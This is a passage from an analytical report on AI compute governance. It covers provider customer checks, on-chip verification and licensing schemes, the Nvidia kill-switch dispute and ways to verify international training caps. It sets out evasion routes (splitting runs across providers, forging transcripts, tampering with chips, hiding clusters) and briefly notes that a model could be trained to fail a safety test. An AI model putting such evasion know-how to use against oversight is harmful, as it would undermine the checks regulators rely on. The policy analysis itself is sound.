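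Training one model this way would be difficult, since chips in different buildings exchange data slowly. Inference is much easier to split, because each site can run its own copy of the model for its own users. The threshold therefore hinders large-scale training more than large-scale use.

A developer could also train a model in stages, moving the unfinished weights from one provider to the next. For example, it could rent 38,000 H100s from seven providers in turn, for two weeks each, and reach 10^26 operations without coming close to that total at any one of them. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to record the cluster's speed as well as the total work, since a cluster that fast is suspicious even if the customer leaves after two weeks. The November rule already takes speed into account, because TPP measures it.

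Providers could catch most of these schemes by comparing records, but Egan and Heim warn that American competition law may restrict what rivals can tell each other, and they ask the government for guidance on what is allowed. It might be simpler for each provider to report its largest customers to an agency that compares the records, much as banks report to the Treasury. That would avoid much of the problem with competition law, but it would also give the government much more information about who uses AI compute.

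### Privacy

The privacy objection is strong against a rule that covers everyone, such as the 2024 proposal, but much weaker against one that starts at hundreds or thousands of AI chips. Customers at that scale are nearly all companies, which European privacy law protects much less than people, and the provider needs only ownership details and records it mostly keeps already. Heim and colleagues propose that providers keep the detailed records themselves and report to the government only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation.

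Foreign customers have another reason to worry, because the checks could be used to spy on them. The records would show which companies were training large models and when. Chinese law requires companies to help the country's intelligence services, and Heim and colleagues report that US intelligence orders in 2022 covered more than 42,000 Microsoft accounts. They suggest that a provider could report a customer in an allied country to that country's own government, which would then share some of the information with Washington. This might satisfy Germany or Japan, but it wouldn't work for customers in China.

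### Customers who go elsewhere

Both papers warned that if the United States alone imposed checks, customers would leave American providers for foreign ones. The United States would then lose business and be unable to monitor the customers it most wanted to watch. Heim and colleagues thought international agreement essential, and suggested a model from banking, where the Financial Action Task Force sets common standards and publishes a list of countries that don't meet them. They also discussed a "club" of countries that would get advanced chips only if they supervised their compute providers.

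The November rule depends on which chips a provider uses, not on the provider's nationality. A Chinese company gains nothing by moving from Amazon to a Malaysian provider if both use Nvidia chips, because the Malaysian provider needs a licence too. It would have to find a provider with chips that the rule doesn't cover, such as Huawei's, but Huawei can't meet demand even in China. For the next few years, this is a convincing answer to the fear that customers will leave.

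It doesn't help much with providers that are willing to break the rule. A data centre with smuggled chips won't apply for a licence, and a foreign operator can accept a customer's false account of who owns it. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) lists the penalties that BIS is considering for countries that tolerate evasion, including import restrictions and new licence requirements. These threats could persuade governments to supervise their data centres, but could also make them want suppliers that Washington doesn't control. China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures the day after the announcement, according to *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (EconoTimes, 2026).

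## Building checks into the chips

Customer checks depend on what a compute provider records and reports, and a provider can keep false records to hide a customer. Some researchers therefore want the chips to supply the evidence. They propose hardware-enabled mechanisms, functions built into a chip or server that report on, prove or limit how people use it. With these, a chip could prove its identity, record its work, stop working when its licence runs out, or exchange data at full speed with only a fixed set of other chips.

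Today's AI chips already have many of the necessary parts. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes the ones in Nvidia's H100. Nvidia fuses a secret key into each H100 at the factory so the chip can sign messages, which location verification requires. At start-up, the chip loads only firmware with a valid signature. Its counters track floating-point operations, memory use and traffic to other chips. The chip can also run code in a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off area that even the machine's owner isn't supposed to see into.

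Similar features keep unauthorised apps off iPhones and let Google confirm that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres, according to CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Aarne, Fist and Withers. But manufacturers don't usually design these features to withstand a well-funded attacker who has the chip in hand, and a developer that wants to break a rule on training could be one.

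### Fingerprints of a training run

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, set out how an inspector could check a training run without seeing the developer's secrets. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.) The scheme works like this:

1. Governments keep a chip registry, starting at the factories.
2. At random moments, a chip's firmware pauses its work and copies the part of the model's weights in its memory. The developer stores the copy. The firmware computes a hash of it, a short fingerprint, and saves this where the developer can't change it.
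3. The developer keeps a training transcript, which contains the settings, the training data in order, and checkpoints (full copies of the weights saved at intervals). It gives the inspector only hashes of the transcript, which commit it to one version without revealing the contents.
4. The inspector picks chips at random from the registry, confirms their serial numbers, looks for signs of tampering and reads the fingerprints.
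5. For each fingerprint, the developer has to produce the matching weights and the transcript of the run that created them.
6. On a small cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection, software starts from one checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next, and compares the result with the developer's record. It does this for segments chosen at random.
7. If the transcript holds up, the same cluster checks it against the rule, for example by adding up the compute or testing the finished model.

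The timing has to be random because a developer who knew when the next fingerprint was due could swap in harmless weights just before it. The comparison also has to allow for small differences, since hardware noise makes two identical runs diverge.

Re-running a whole training run would cost as much as the original, but a sample is enough to expose most false transcripts. If 1 per cent of the segments are false, the chance that 300 random checks find at least one is

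1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95.

The number of checks needed depends heavily on the share of false segments and hardly at all on the length of the run. If only 0.1 per cent of segments were false, the inspector would need about 3,000 checks.

If Meta had divided the training of Llama 3.1 into 10,000 segments, re-running 300 of them would take 3 per cent of the original compute, or about 925,000 H100-hours. That would cost $2.7 million at late November 2026 rental prices. Shorter segments would each take less compute to re-run but would require more checkpoints, and even 10,000 copies of Llama's weights take up 8.1 million gigabytes. Shavit expects developers to accept a 1 per cent overhead much more readily than a 20 per cent one.

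### How many chips to inspect

The inspector also has to find a chip that took part in the forbidden run. Suppose a company owns a million H100s and secretly trains a model past a limit of 10^26 FLOP. A fingerprint proves the violation only if the chip took it after the run had passed the limit, so Shavit calculates the odds for runs that continue to twice the limit. (An inspector who wants to catch smaller violations can start from half the legal limit.)

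To perform the second 10^26 operations within 30 days, the company needs at least 39,000 chips, even if they all run at full speed. If each chip takes a fingerprint every ten days on average, about 95 per cent of them will take at least one in that time. About 3.7 per cent of the company's chips then hold evidence, and the chance of finding it by inspecting 61 chips is

1 − (1 − 0.037)^61 ≈ 0.90.

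Shavit assumes that one inspector can examine at least 1,000 chips a year, so 61 a month is less than one person's work. He estimates that catching a run of 10^25 FLOP anywhere in the world would take 232,000 inspections a year and about 232 inspectors, given a future stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021. Catching a run the size of GPT-3's among 10 million H100s would take more than two million inspections a year, so the scheme is practical only for large runs.

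### Forged transcripts

These calculations assume that re-running a false segment exposes it. If a developer can invent a transcript that passes the test, extra checks won't help. Shavit's method builds on "proof of learning", a technique for showing who trained a model, and other researchers have found ways to fool the original version. An inspector faces a harder problem, because the developer has the real transcript and may be willing to use more compute on forgery than on training.

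Shavit leaves this problem open but suggests some defences. Inspectors could keep some of their tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do. They could require every run to start from random weights made by a known generator, so that a developer can't report one long run as several short ones. A developer could also commit to its data and settings before training, when it can't yet know the fingerprints. It is hard to see how this would work for reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of its training data as it goes. This gap was fairly small in 2023 but is large now that developers put much more compute into reinforcement learning.

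The scheme has another gap because AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, which the firmware can't easily distinguish from AI work. Until it can, some chips will have to be exempt, and the inspector can verify only the rest. The exempt share would have to be small, since 100,000 unmonitored H100s could perform 10^26 operations in about a month.

### Licences and fixed sets

Shavit's scheme normally detects violations after they happen, but requiring a licence for a chip to run could prevent them. Aarne, Fist and Withers propose a hardened security module on every high-end data-centre chip. The module would keep the chip from running unless its firmware was up to date and it had a valid operating licence, where the rules required one.

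Kulp and colleagues at RAND described a version called offline licensing in 2024. A regulator signs a small file for a chip, and the chip checks the signature itself, without a network connection. When the licence expires, the chip falls to 1 per cent of its normal performance. *Resourced Authority* (2026) describes a file that can also limit how much computing the chip may do before it needs a new licence.

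A budget would give a regulator a direct way to limit training. If each licence covered a month's work by one H100, a developer would need about 100,000 licences to train a model with 10^26 FLOP, and the regulator would know who had received that many. Chips with expired licences would be little help, because 100,000 H100s running at 1 per cent of their normal performance would take about eight years to train the same model. But a company serving a popular chatbot might need just as many licences, so the regulator would still have to find out what each large customer was using them for.

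Kulp and colleagues also proposed the fixed set, in which a chip can exchange data quickly only with an approved group of other chips. BIS once asked for comments on limiting exchanges outside such a group to 1 GB/s. At that speed, sending one copy of Llama 3.1's weights would take 13.5 minutes, compared with 1.4 seconds at the 600 GB/s of an A100. Ordinary training requires constant exchanges, so it would be extremely slow over such a connection.

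Newer training methods exchange data much less often. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. The largest of these is about a fortieth the size of Llama 3.1, so a fixed set might still obstruct frontier training today. But it probably won't be reliable for chips that are years away from wide use. The paper also found no published analysis of which speed limit would stop frontier training and still allow legitimate scientific computing.

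A simple form of offline licensing could come much sooner, perhaps within about a year as a firmware update to existing chips, because the H100 appears to have the security features it needs. But an attacker with physical access could probably defeat it. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), Petrie therefore proposes building thousands of separate security blocks into future chips, so that an attacker would have to defeat a great many of them. Each block would check the licence and control some essential circuitry. At up to 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 blocks would use up to 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

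### Flexible guarantees

The designs so far largely fix in advance what a chip can check. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes hardware whose rules people can change later. The AI chip and its memory would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which would monitor everything that goes in or out. If anyone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys, and it could also blow microscopic fuses to destroy the AI chip.

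The guarantee processor could sign records of the chip's work and combine them with records from thousands of other processors. A developer could then prove that training a model took less than 10^26 FLOP without revealing the exact figure. In the mildest version, described in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the processor only issues signed certificates, and the owner decides whether to show them to anyone. A stricter version would enforce rules, for example by blocking a large training run that left out a required safety test. Those rules could come from the owner, a government or a group of governments.

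Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they say early versions may be less secure and support only simpler rules. They suggest starting with a modified network card that serves a whole server, protected by locks, seals and cameras. Routing all of a chip's traffic through the card or processor might slow the chip down, but nobody seems to have published an estimate of how much.

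Even perfect hardware couldn't detect a user's intentions. Petrie and colleagues give the example of searching a computer system for weaknesses, which looks the same at the chip level whether the user wants to repair them or exploit them. A required safety test also has limits, because a developer could train the model to do badly on it.

### How ready the designs are

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 mechanisms from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Seven are for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement. All the mechanisms it rates as fully deployable, such as billing records, power meters, physical inspections and export controls, work outside the chip. The table combines these ratings with the designers' own estimates.

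| Design | What it needs | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Shavit's fingerprints | Logging firmware, a chip registry, inspectors, a trusted cluster and a reliable test for forged transcripts | Needs research |
| Aarne, Fist and Withers' security module | A hardened module on each chip, ownership records and some inspections | 18 months to 4 years of development |
| Offline licensing | A tamper-resistant operation counter and someone to issue licences | Simple firmware version perhaps within a year; secure version needs research |
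| Fixed set | New limits on networking inside the chip | Speculative |
| Embedded off-switches | Thousands of security blocks in a new chip design | Needs research, then years to replace old chips |
| Flexible guarantees | A guarantee processor and a tamper-proof enclosure | Needs research; physical security alone could take several years |

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes flexible guarantees as conceptual and recommends pursuing offline licensing and fixed sets in parallel. Pursuing licensing makes sense because a version of it could arrive soon, but the case for fixed sets is much weaker.

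There is very little to report about prototypes. The taxonomy cites an assessment by Barnett and colleagues that found no working prototypes of on-chip mechanisms, and adds that none exists for a system that needs several parties' signatures before training can start. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) agrees that the enforcement ideas are still mostly policy proposals, not designs that an engineer could build. (It explores a different kind of control, one that slows a chip only when necessary and treats the AI model itself as the possible attacker.)

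Related commercial products already exist. Intel has sold processors with features that customers pay to unlock, and Nvidia has used signed firmware to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics cards. An H100 can give a customer signed evidence of what software it is running. According to the taxonomy, however, this worked only for single GPUs, with support for larger groups promised for a later generation. A frontier training run uses tens of thousands of GPUs. These products show that a chip can enforce a licence or sign a report, but none was built to resist a hostile government.

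### Tampering

Shavit concedes that an owner with unlimited physical access can probably break a chip's protections. The record of trusted execution environments supports this. Researchers have repeatedly broken into Intel's SGX, which was meant to keep data secret from a machine's owner, and some of their attacks needed no physical access.

The designers' main reply is that a chip only has to show that someone has tampered with it. Most physical attacks leave damage, and an inspector needs to find only one damaged chip. In the earlier example, the company would have to disable the fingerprints on 39,000 chips without leaving a mark, and the same 61 inspections would have about a 90 per cent chance of covering at least one of them. CNAS recommends making chips tamper-evident before trying to make them tamper-proof. This is a good answer where inspectors can visit, but it means the chips can't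 replace them.

A chip could also leave the factory with a hidden flaw. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviews the ways to confirm that a manufacturer made a chip as designed, and finds that no single technique gives enough protection. Petrie and colleagues propose publishing the design, which would let outsiders check it for back doors. They would also take some finished chips apart to compare them with the design, but this destroys those chips and provides less evidence about the others.

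### Nvidia, China and the kill switch

In the summer of 2025, shortly after Washington lifted its restrictions on Nvidia's H20 chip, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain whether the chip had a back door, PC Gamer reports. Nvidia denied that it did. About a week later, on 5 August, its chief security officer, David Reber, published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. *Nvidia warns of “disaster” if it has to put kill switch* (Brodkin, 2025) describes Reber's piece as both a reply to China and an appeal to American policymakers. Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* notes that the Chip Security Act, then before Congress, left open the possibility of remote kill switches later.

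Reber argued that a built-in switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", because anyone who learned to use it could shut down hospital scanners or air-traffic systems. He compared it to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. He cited the Clipper Chip, a US government encryption chip from 1993 that gave officials a way to read users' messages. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and it made people trust the technology less. Reber did not object to features such as remotely wiping a lost phone, because the owner chooses to use them.

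Aarne, Fist and Withers reply that they reject hidden monitoring and back doors. They would apply their mechanisms mainly to data-centre chips, which leaves out most of the scanners and cars on Nvidia's list. An offline licence expires on its own, so the chip doesn't need to accept a remote command. Petrie and colleagues would keep the self-destruct circuit separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger self-destruction over a network.

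These replies answer the charge of secrecy well, but the danger of a single point of failure remains. A thief who stole the signing key could license smuggled chips, and an attack that stopped the licensing office from issuing renewals could eventually halt every chip that needed them. Long licences would give the office time to recover, but would also let a smuggler use a stolen chip for longer.

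Nvidia has been more willing to track chips than to build in a way to turn them off. The private assurance that Representative Bill Foster described was about tracking, and CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* (2026) reports that the company was expanding its own tracking. The March 2026 text of the Chip Security Act, as Rehman quotes it, also calls for a way to verify whether someone has diverted a chip, which doesn't require the ability to turn it off.

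### Old chips and lost customers

The taxonomy estimates that leading companies would take between 18 months and four years to develop these mechanisms, and that the new chips would then take four more years to spread. On that schedule, a project that began in December 2026 would finish between mid-2032 and late 2034. By then China may have loosened some of today's chokepoints, weakening the control they give over what goes into every advanced chip.

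Old chips would keep working in the meantime. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts that they will run for years with few or no guarantees. Shavit expects them to matter less as new chips get faster. That is true of the largest training runs, but better algorithms will also let old chips train models that only a frontier cluster could train today. Firmware updates, seals and cameras could cover some of the old chips if governments can find them.

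Foreign customers may not want a chip that somebody else can limit, so proposals usually offer them something in return. CNAS (2024) recommends promising that new export restrictions won't apply to chips with approved security features. A 2025 proposal on rebuilding.tech would have let buyers in riskier countries order more chips without a licence if the chips had a "High Security" certificate. This could appeal to a Malaysian company that now needs a licence for every H100, but it offers nothing to a German company that can already buy them freely. Nvidia would therefore probably lose some goodwill among America's allies if a rule covered all chips.

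### Who holds the keys

The political problem, according to *Resourced Authority*, is that whoever holds the licence-signing key is the governing authority. This applies to flexible guarantees too. Petrie and colleagues suggest that each device might need a firmware update every three months and stop working without one. Whoever signs the updates could then withhold them to shut down a country's chips, even if the design had no kill switch.

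Several governments could share control of the updates. If five share it and all have to sign, any one of them can stop every chip by refusing. If three signatures are enough, no single government can do that, but three can impose rules on the other two. Petrie and colleagues favour requiring several major states to approve each rule, and discuss a list of permitted uses that nobody could later revoke.

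They also point out that devices that verify claims but enforce nothing give governments no new power to coerce. This is true of the hardware, but a government could still pass a law requiring owners to hand over the certificates. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists owners' privacy among the problems engineers still have to solve.

Shared control is also one of the least developed parts of the field. The taxonomy rates it as speculative, partly because nobody has settled who the signatories would be or what would happen if one stopped responding. Until those questions are settled, a country that accepts licensed chips will have to trust whichever company or government signs the licences, most likely Nvidia or the US government.

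## Verifying compute limits between countries

Suppose the United States and China agree to limit the compute used to train any one model and to report their large training runs. Each government would fear that the other was secretly training a larger model while its own companies kept to the limit. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that rivals may cooperate against a shared danger, as the United States and the Soviet Union did on nuclear weapons, but perhaps only if each can check that the other is complying.

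Inspectors would have to know where the chips are, rule out large undeclared clusters, and confirm that declared clusters are used as their owners say. A government that wants to cheat will look for the weakest of these checks, so the system is only about as good as that check.

### Where the chips are

New chips are easier to track because nearly all of them come from a handful of factories. Inspectors could record each chip there and follow it to a data centre. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) think this would work with today's supply chain. They don't believe anyone could currently build a secret factory for frontier AI chips, and in the worst case governments could halt production.

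Chips already sold are much harder to find. Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten put the world stock at 20.2 million H100 equivalents. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.1 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Those chips are probably scattered, but if gathered in one place, they could perform 10^26 operations in about three days at 40 per cent utilisation.

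An inspector can also know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers only about 15 per cent of the chip stock, although it deliberately leaves out smaller sites.

Inspectors could start visiting declared data centres immediately. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes visits in which inspectors count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Timing a chip's replies to check its location would be less intrusive, but using this method between rival states would require better protection for the chips' secret keys.

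### Clusters that nobody declared

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang write in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that satellites can easily detect undeclared data centres, which is roughly true of large ones. Koopmanschap and Barten put the lower limit for detection at about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s. A site of that size needs cooling towers or large chillers but can fit in a building of 2,000 square metres, and very few buildings that small have a cooling tower. A site with 1,000 H100s has cooling equipment like that of a hospital or supermarket, and a cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

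The 10-megawatt figure is based on a single study by Joshua Clymer, whose program found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may well do better. But the figure also assumes that nobody is trying to hide data centres, and Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a determined government could hide 10,000 H100s or even 100,000.

Electricity records help inspectors a little in finding data centres. A data centre draws power steadily day and night, unlike most commercial buildings, but paper mills, smelters and cryptocurrency mines do too. Inspectors would also need the local power company to cooperate, which is unlikely if its government is cheating.

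Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings. People may also reveal a hidden site. Baker and colleagues point out that a government could hide a data centre underwater, but might have to hire one of the few companies that have built one, and its staff might disclose the project.

### What the declared clusters are doing

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification for clusters that inspectors can visit. Each could in principle check everything in the agreement, including whether hidden clusters exist, so one layer could catch what another missed.

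| Layer | How it works | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip signs records of its own work | Needs research and perhaps new chips | Neither country may trust the other's chips |
| Network taps | Devices sample the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared job | Needs research | The best versions need redesigned networking hardware |
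| Sensors | Meters record power use and other signals, and inspectors re-run parts of the declared work | Needs research | Small violations could go unnoticed |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence, perhaps for a reward | Could start soon | A small, loyal team may keep quiet |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Could start soon | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Each country spies on the other | Already exists | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

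The sensors support what Baker and colleagues call compute accounting, in which inspectors work out how much computing a cluster could have done, subtract the work its owner can prove, and check whether the remainder is large enough for a violation. For example, 20,000 H100s provide 14.4 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 chip-hours at 40 per cent utilisation, so the owner would have to account for more than 95 per cent of the cluster's time to rule one out that month. A cheating owner could also spread the run over several months, and detecting it would then require even more precise accounts. If the cap were 10^26 FLOP, a violation would take the whole cluster nearly five months, so rough accounts would be enough to detect it.

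Inspectors also have to examine the declared work without learning trade secrets. Baker and colleagues propose using a small trusted cluster like the one in Shavit's scheme. The inspecting country would supply and run the machines, while the country under inspection would control the room and let out only the agreed result, such as "pass" or "fail".

The verification layers that rely on people need no new technology, and building a frontier model takes many people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for its Gemini models. But a secret project could use a much smaller and more carefully chosen team, and as AI does more of the engineering, fewer people will know enough to report it.

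Scher and Thiergart warn that the vast majority of the methods they review need years of research, but they think inspectors with enough physical access can often make up for missing technology. One of their more practical ideas, a version of the fixed set, needs only minor changes to existing technology. Inspectors would divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips and limit each group's outside connections to speeds just fast enough to carry a chatbot's answers. They could enforce these limits without reading any code.

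### How far chips resemble uranium

Sastry and colleagues' comparison of AI chips to uranium-enrichment equipment holds up well on supply, where chips may even be easier to control. Haydn Belfield notes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that each item controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the countries that coordinate nuclear exports, has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Chips also go out of date within a few years, so a country can't stay at the frontier for long by stockpiling them.

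The comparison with uranium is much weaker once a country has the chips. Inspectors can tell reactor fuel from bomb material by measuring how enriched the uranium is, but a chip that serves a chatbot may be identical to one that trains a forbidden model. The compute needed for a given level of AI performance also falls by roughly two-thirds every year, which isn't true of the uranium needed for a bomb. And a finished model, unlike a bomb, costs almost nothing to copy.

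Critics of an "IAEA for AI", modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, add that governments agreed more about the danger of nuclear weapons than they do about the danger of AI. Belfield replies that independent tests of frontier models will supply the evidence. They may, but two governments can accept the same test results and still disagree about what to give up. The uranium comparison is a good argument for controlling who gets chips, but it doesn't reliably indicate how long a fixed limit on their use will last.

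### Inspections, sabotage or a ban

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would set safety standards, eventually inspect the largest data centres, and help members share the benefits of AI. A second treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would give countries a reason to join, because its members wouldn't export large quantities of the best chips to any country the agency hadn't found compliant. The main suppliers are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so only a few governments would have to agree at the start.

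This plan builds on national rules that apply above about 10^26 FLOP, a threshold Belfield expects to rise, and sets no permanent cap on training. He thinks the agency would more likely begin with American allies than with China. Starting with allies would make the agency easier to create, but it would leave out China, the rival whose training runs the US government most wants to check.

Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect great powers to restrain themselves voluntarily. They call a treaty without verification "toothless" and rely on deterrence instead. They expect that if one country tried to dominate the others with AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. The rivals would start with spying and hidden cyberattacks and, if those failed, might bomb the data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues think this threat already exists and would give governments a reason to accept inspections, to show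 that their data centres were harmless.

They also propose "compute security", or treating AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need licences that named the recipient, cameras would confirm that chips stayed where they belonged, and inspectors would watch the disposal of old ones. The aim is to keep chips from terrorists and small rogue states. The weak point of the wider strategy is that deterrence also depends on detecting hidden clusters, since a government can't sabotage a project it hasn't found. A mistaken attack on an ordinary data centre could also start the conflict that deterrence is supposed to prevent.

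The strictest proposal is MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for training above 10^22. Any group of more than 16 H100s (16 were worth about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be kept at a monitored site. The United States and China would lead the agreement and use benefits or, if necessary, sanctions to bring in other countries. People could keep using existing models.

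Other proposals would permit much larger runs. The table lists the caps that Koopmanschap and Barten collected and adds how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach them at 40 per cent utilisation.

| Proposal | Licence or monitoring above | Ban above | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 | 10^24 | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
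| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | Not set | 10^25 | 10 months | 29 days | 3 days |
| *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* | 10^25 | 10^27 | 80 years | 8 years | 10 months |

Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and they think setting the cap too high would be far worse than setting it too low. They also expect better methods to make models trained with 10^24 FLOP more capable by the time any agreement takes effect. DeepSeek's R1, trained with about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, is already over the cap.

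This caution makes the ban very hard to verify. A site with 1,000 H100s, which satellites would probably miss, could break it in a month. With a cap of 10^27 FLOP, a hidden cluster would need around 100,000 H100s to exceed the limit within a year, and that many would be difficult to conceal. But if David Sacks is right that the leading models already take about 10^27 FLOP, that cap would only stop them from getting larger.

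The proposals with higher caps add other protections. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, also limits a cluster's speed to 10^19 FLOP/s, or about 10,000 H100s, so a lawful cluster running at full speed would need three years to reach 10^27 FLOP. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre proposes chips that report their computing directly to an international agency, which could lower the cap as algorithms improve. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests deciding when to lower the cap by watching for models that match earlier test scores with less compute.

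### What could close the option

A government that doesn't want a cap today may want one later. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett examines 15 developments that could make it too late to impose one and rates how easily governments could reverse each. He considers five almost impossible to reverse, including better algorithms and the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model. He rates the spread of chips and of distributed training methods as difficult but not impossible to reverse.

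Distributed training means spreading one run over many clusters, each of which may be too small for anyone to monitor. The evidence so far is modest. Even if the start-ups that trained 10-billion-parameter models across continents had used as many tokens as Meta used for Llama 3.1, each model would have taken

6 × 10^10 × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 9.4 × 10^23 FLOP.

That is just under MIRI's ban, but less than a hundredth of 10^26.

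Slow connections also waste some of the chips' time, though Barnett gives no figure for this loss. At 40 per cent utilisation, 61 clusters of 16 H100s could perform 10^24 operations in a month. If distribution halved their utilisation, the same work would take 122 clusters, which a government could easily afford. Reaching 10^26 operations in a month at the lower rate would take about 12,000 clusters, or 195,000 chips. The lost efficiency would therefore be little obstacle to exceeding a low cap but would make a high one considerably harder to exceed, at least until the methods improve. Frontier companies are still publishing research on improving them.

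Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, or asking internet providers to look for traffic from distributed training runs, though a skilled developer might disguise that traffic. Governments could also lower the size limit for unmonitored clusters, but inspectors would then have to visit many more sites.

Better algorithms would force them to do this anyway. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, MIRI's limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to a single H100 within about two and a half years to give the same protection. After that, inspectors would have to start checking ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban research into better algorithms as well. They cite an estimate that the transformer (the network design behind today's language models) cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years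 of progress at once.

The research ban is probably the hardest part of their plan to defend. They partly concede this, calling such bans "normally a bad idea". Governments would enforce the ban partly by interviewing the thousands or tens of thousands of people with the necessary skills. Barnett warns that this would work far less well if AI systems could do the research themselves, which companies are racing to achieve.

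More chips are going to more places, and governments may stockpile them in secret if they expect a ban. Barnett recommends that small customers rent chips instead of buying them, which would keep the hardware in a few large data centres with little burden on most users. This seems sensible even for a government that never intends to limit compute, because it also makes smuggling easier to detect.

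### Whether governments would agree

Countries have often objected to inspectors. The Soviet Union's refusal to allow them held up arms control during the Cold War, and the agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites and other remote monitoring. In the 1990s American drug companies, worried about trade secrets, lobbied against inspections under the treaty banning biological weapons. AI companies have similar secrets to protect, and some AI chips are in military data centres. Barnett responds by citing the START treaties, under which Washington and Moscow accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. If two countries couldn't trust any method of monitoring their chips, they could switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm it, but they would also lose the benefits of running existing models.

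Another objection is that a system for tracking chips and researchers would be useful to an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues accept this but reply that superintelligence could give perhaps one to ten people far more power. This reply will persuade only people who think superintelligence is a real prospect. The United States would also give up its lead in AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that if it paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

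In late 2025 Scher and colleagues wrote that the political will for their agreement didn't exist, and in 2026 Barnett still thought world leaders were unlikely to accept such inspections. Both favour starting with something smaller. Barnett suggests that the United States and China tell each other where their major AI data centres are and how capable their unreleased models have become. There is a precedent for sharing locations. Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons were based.
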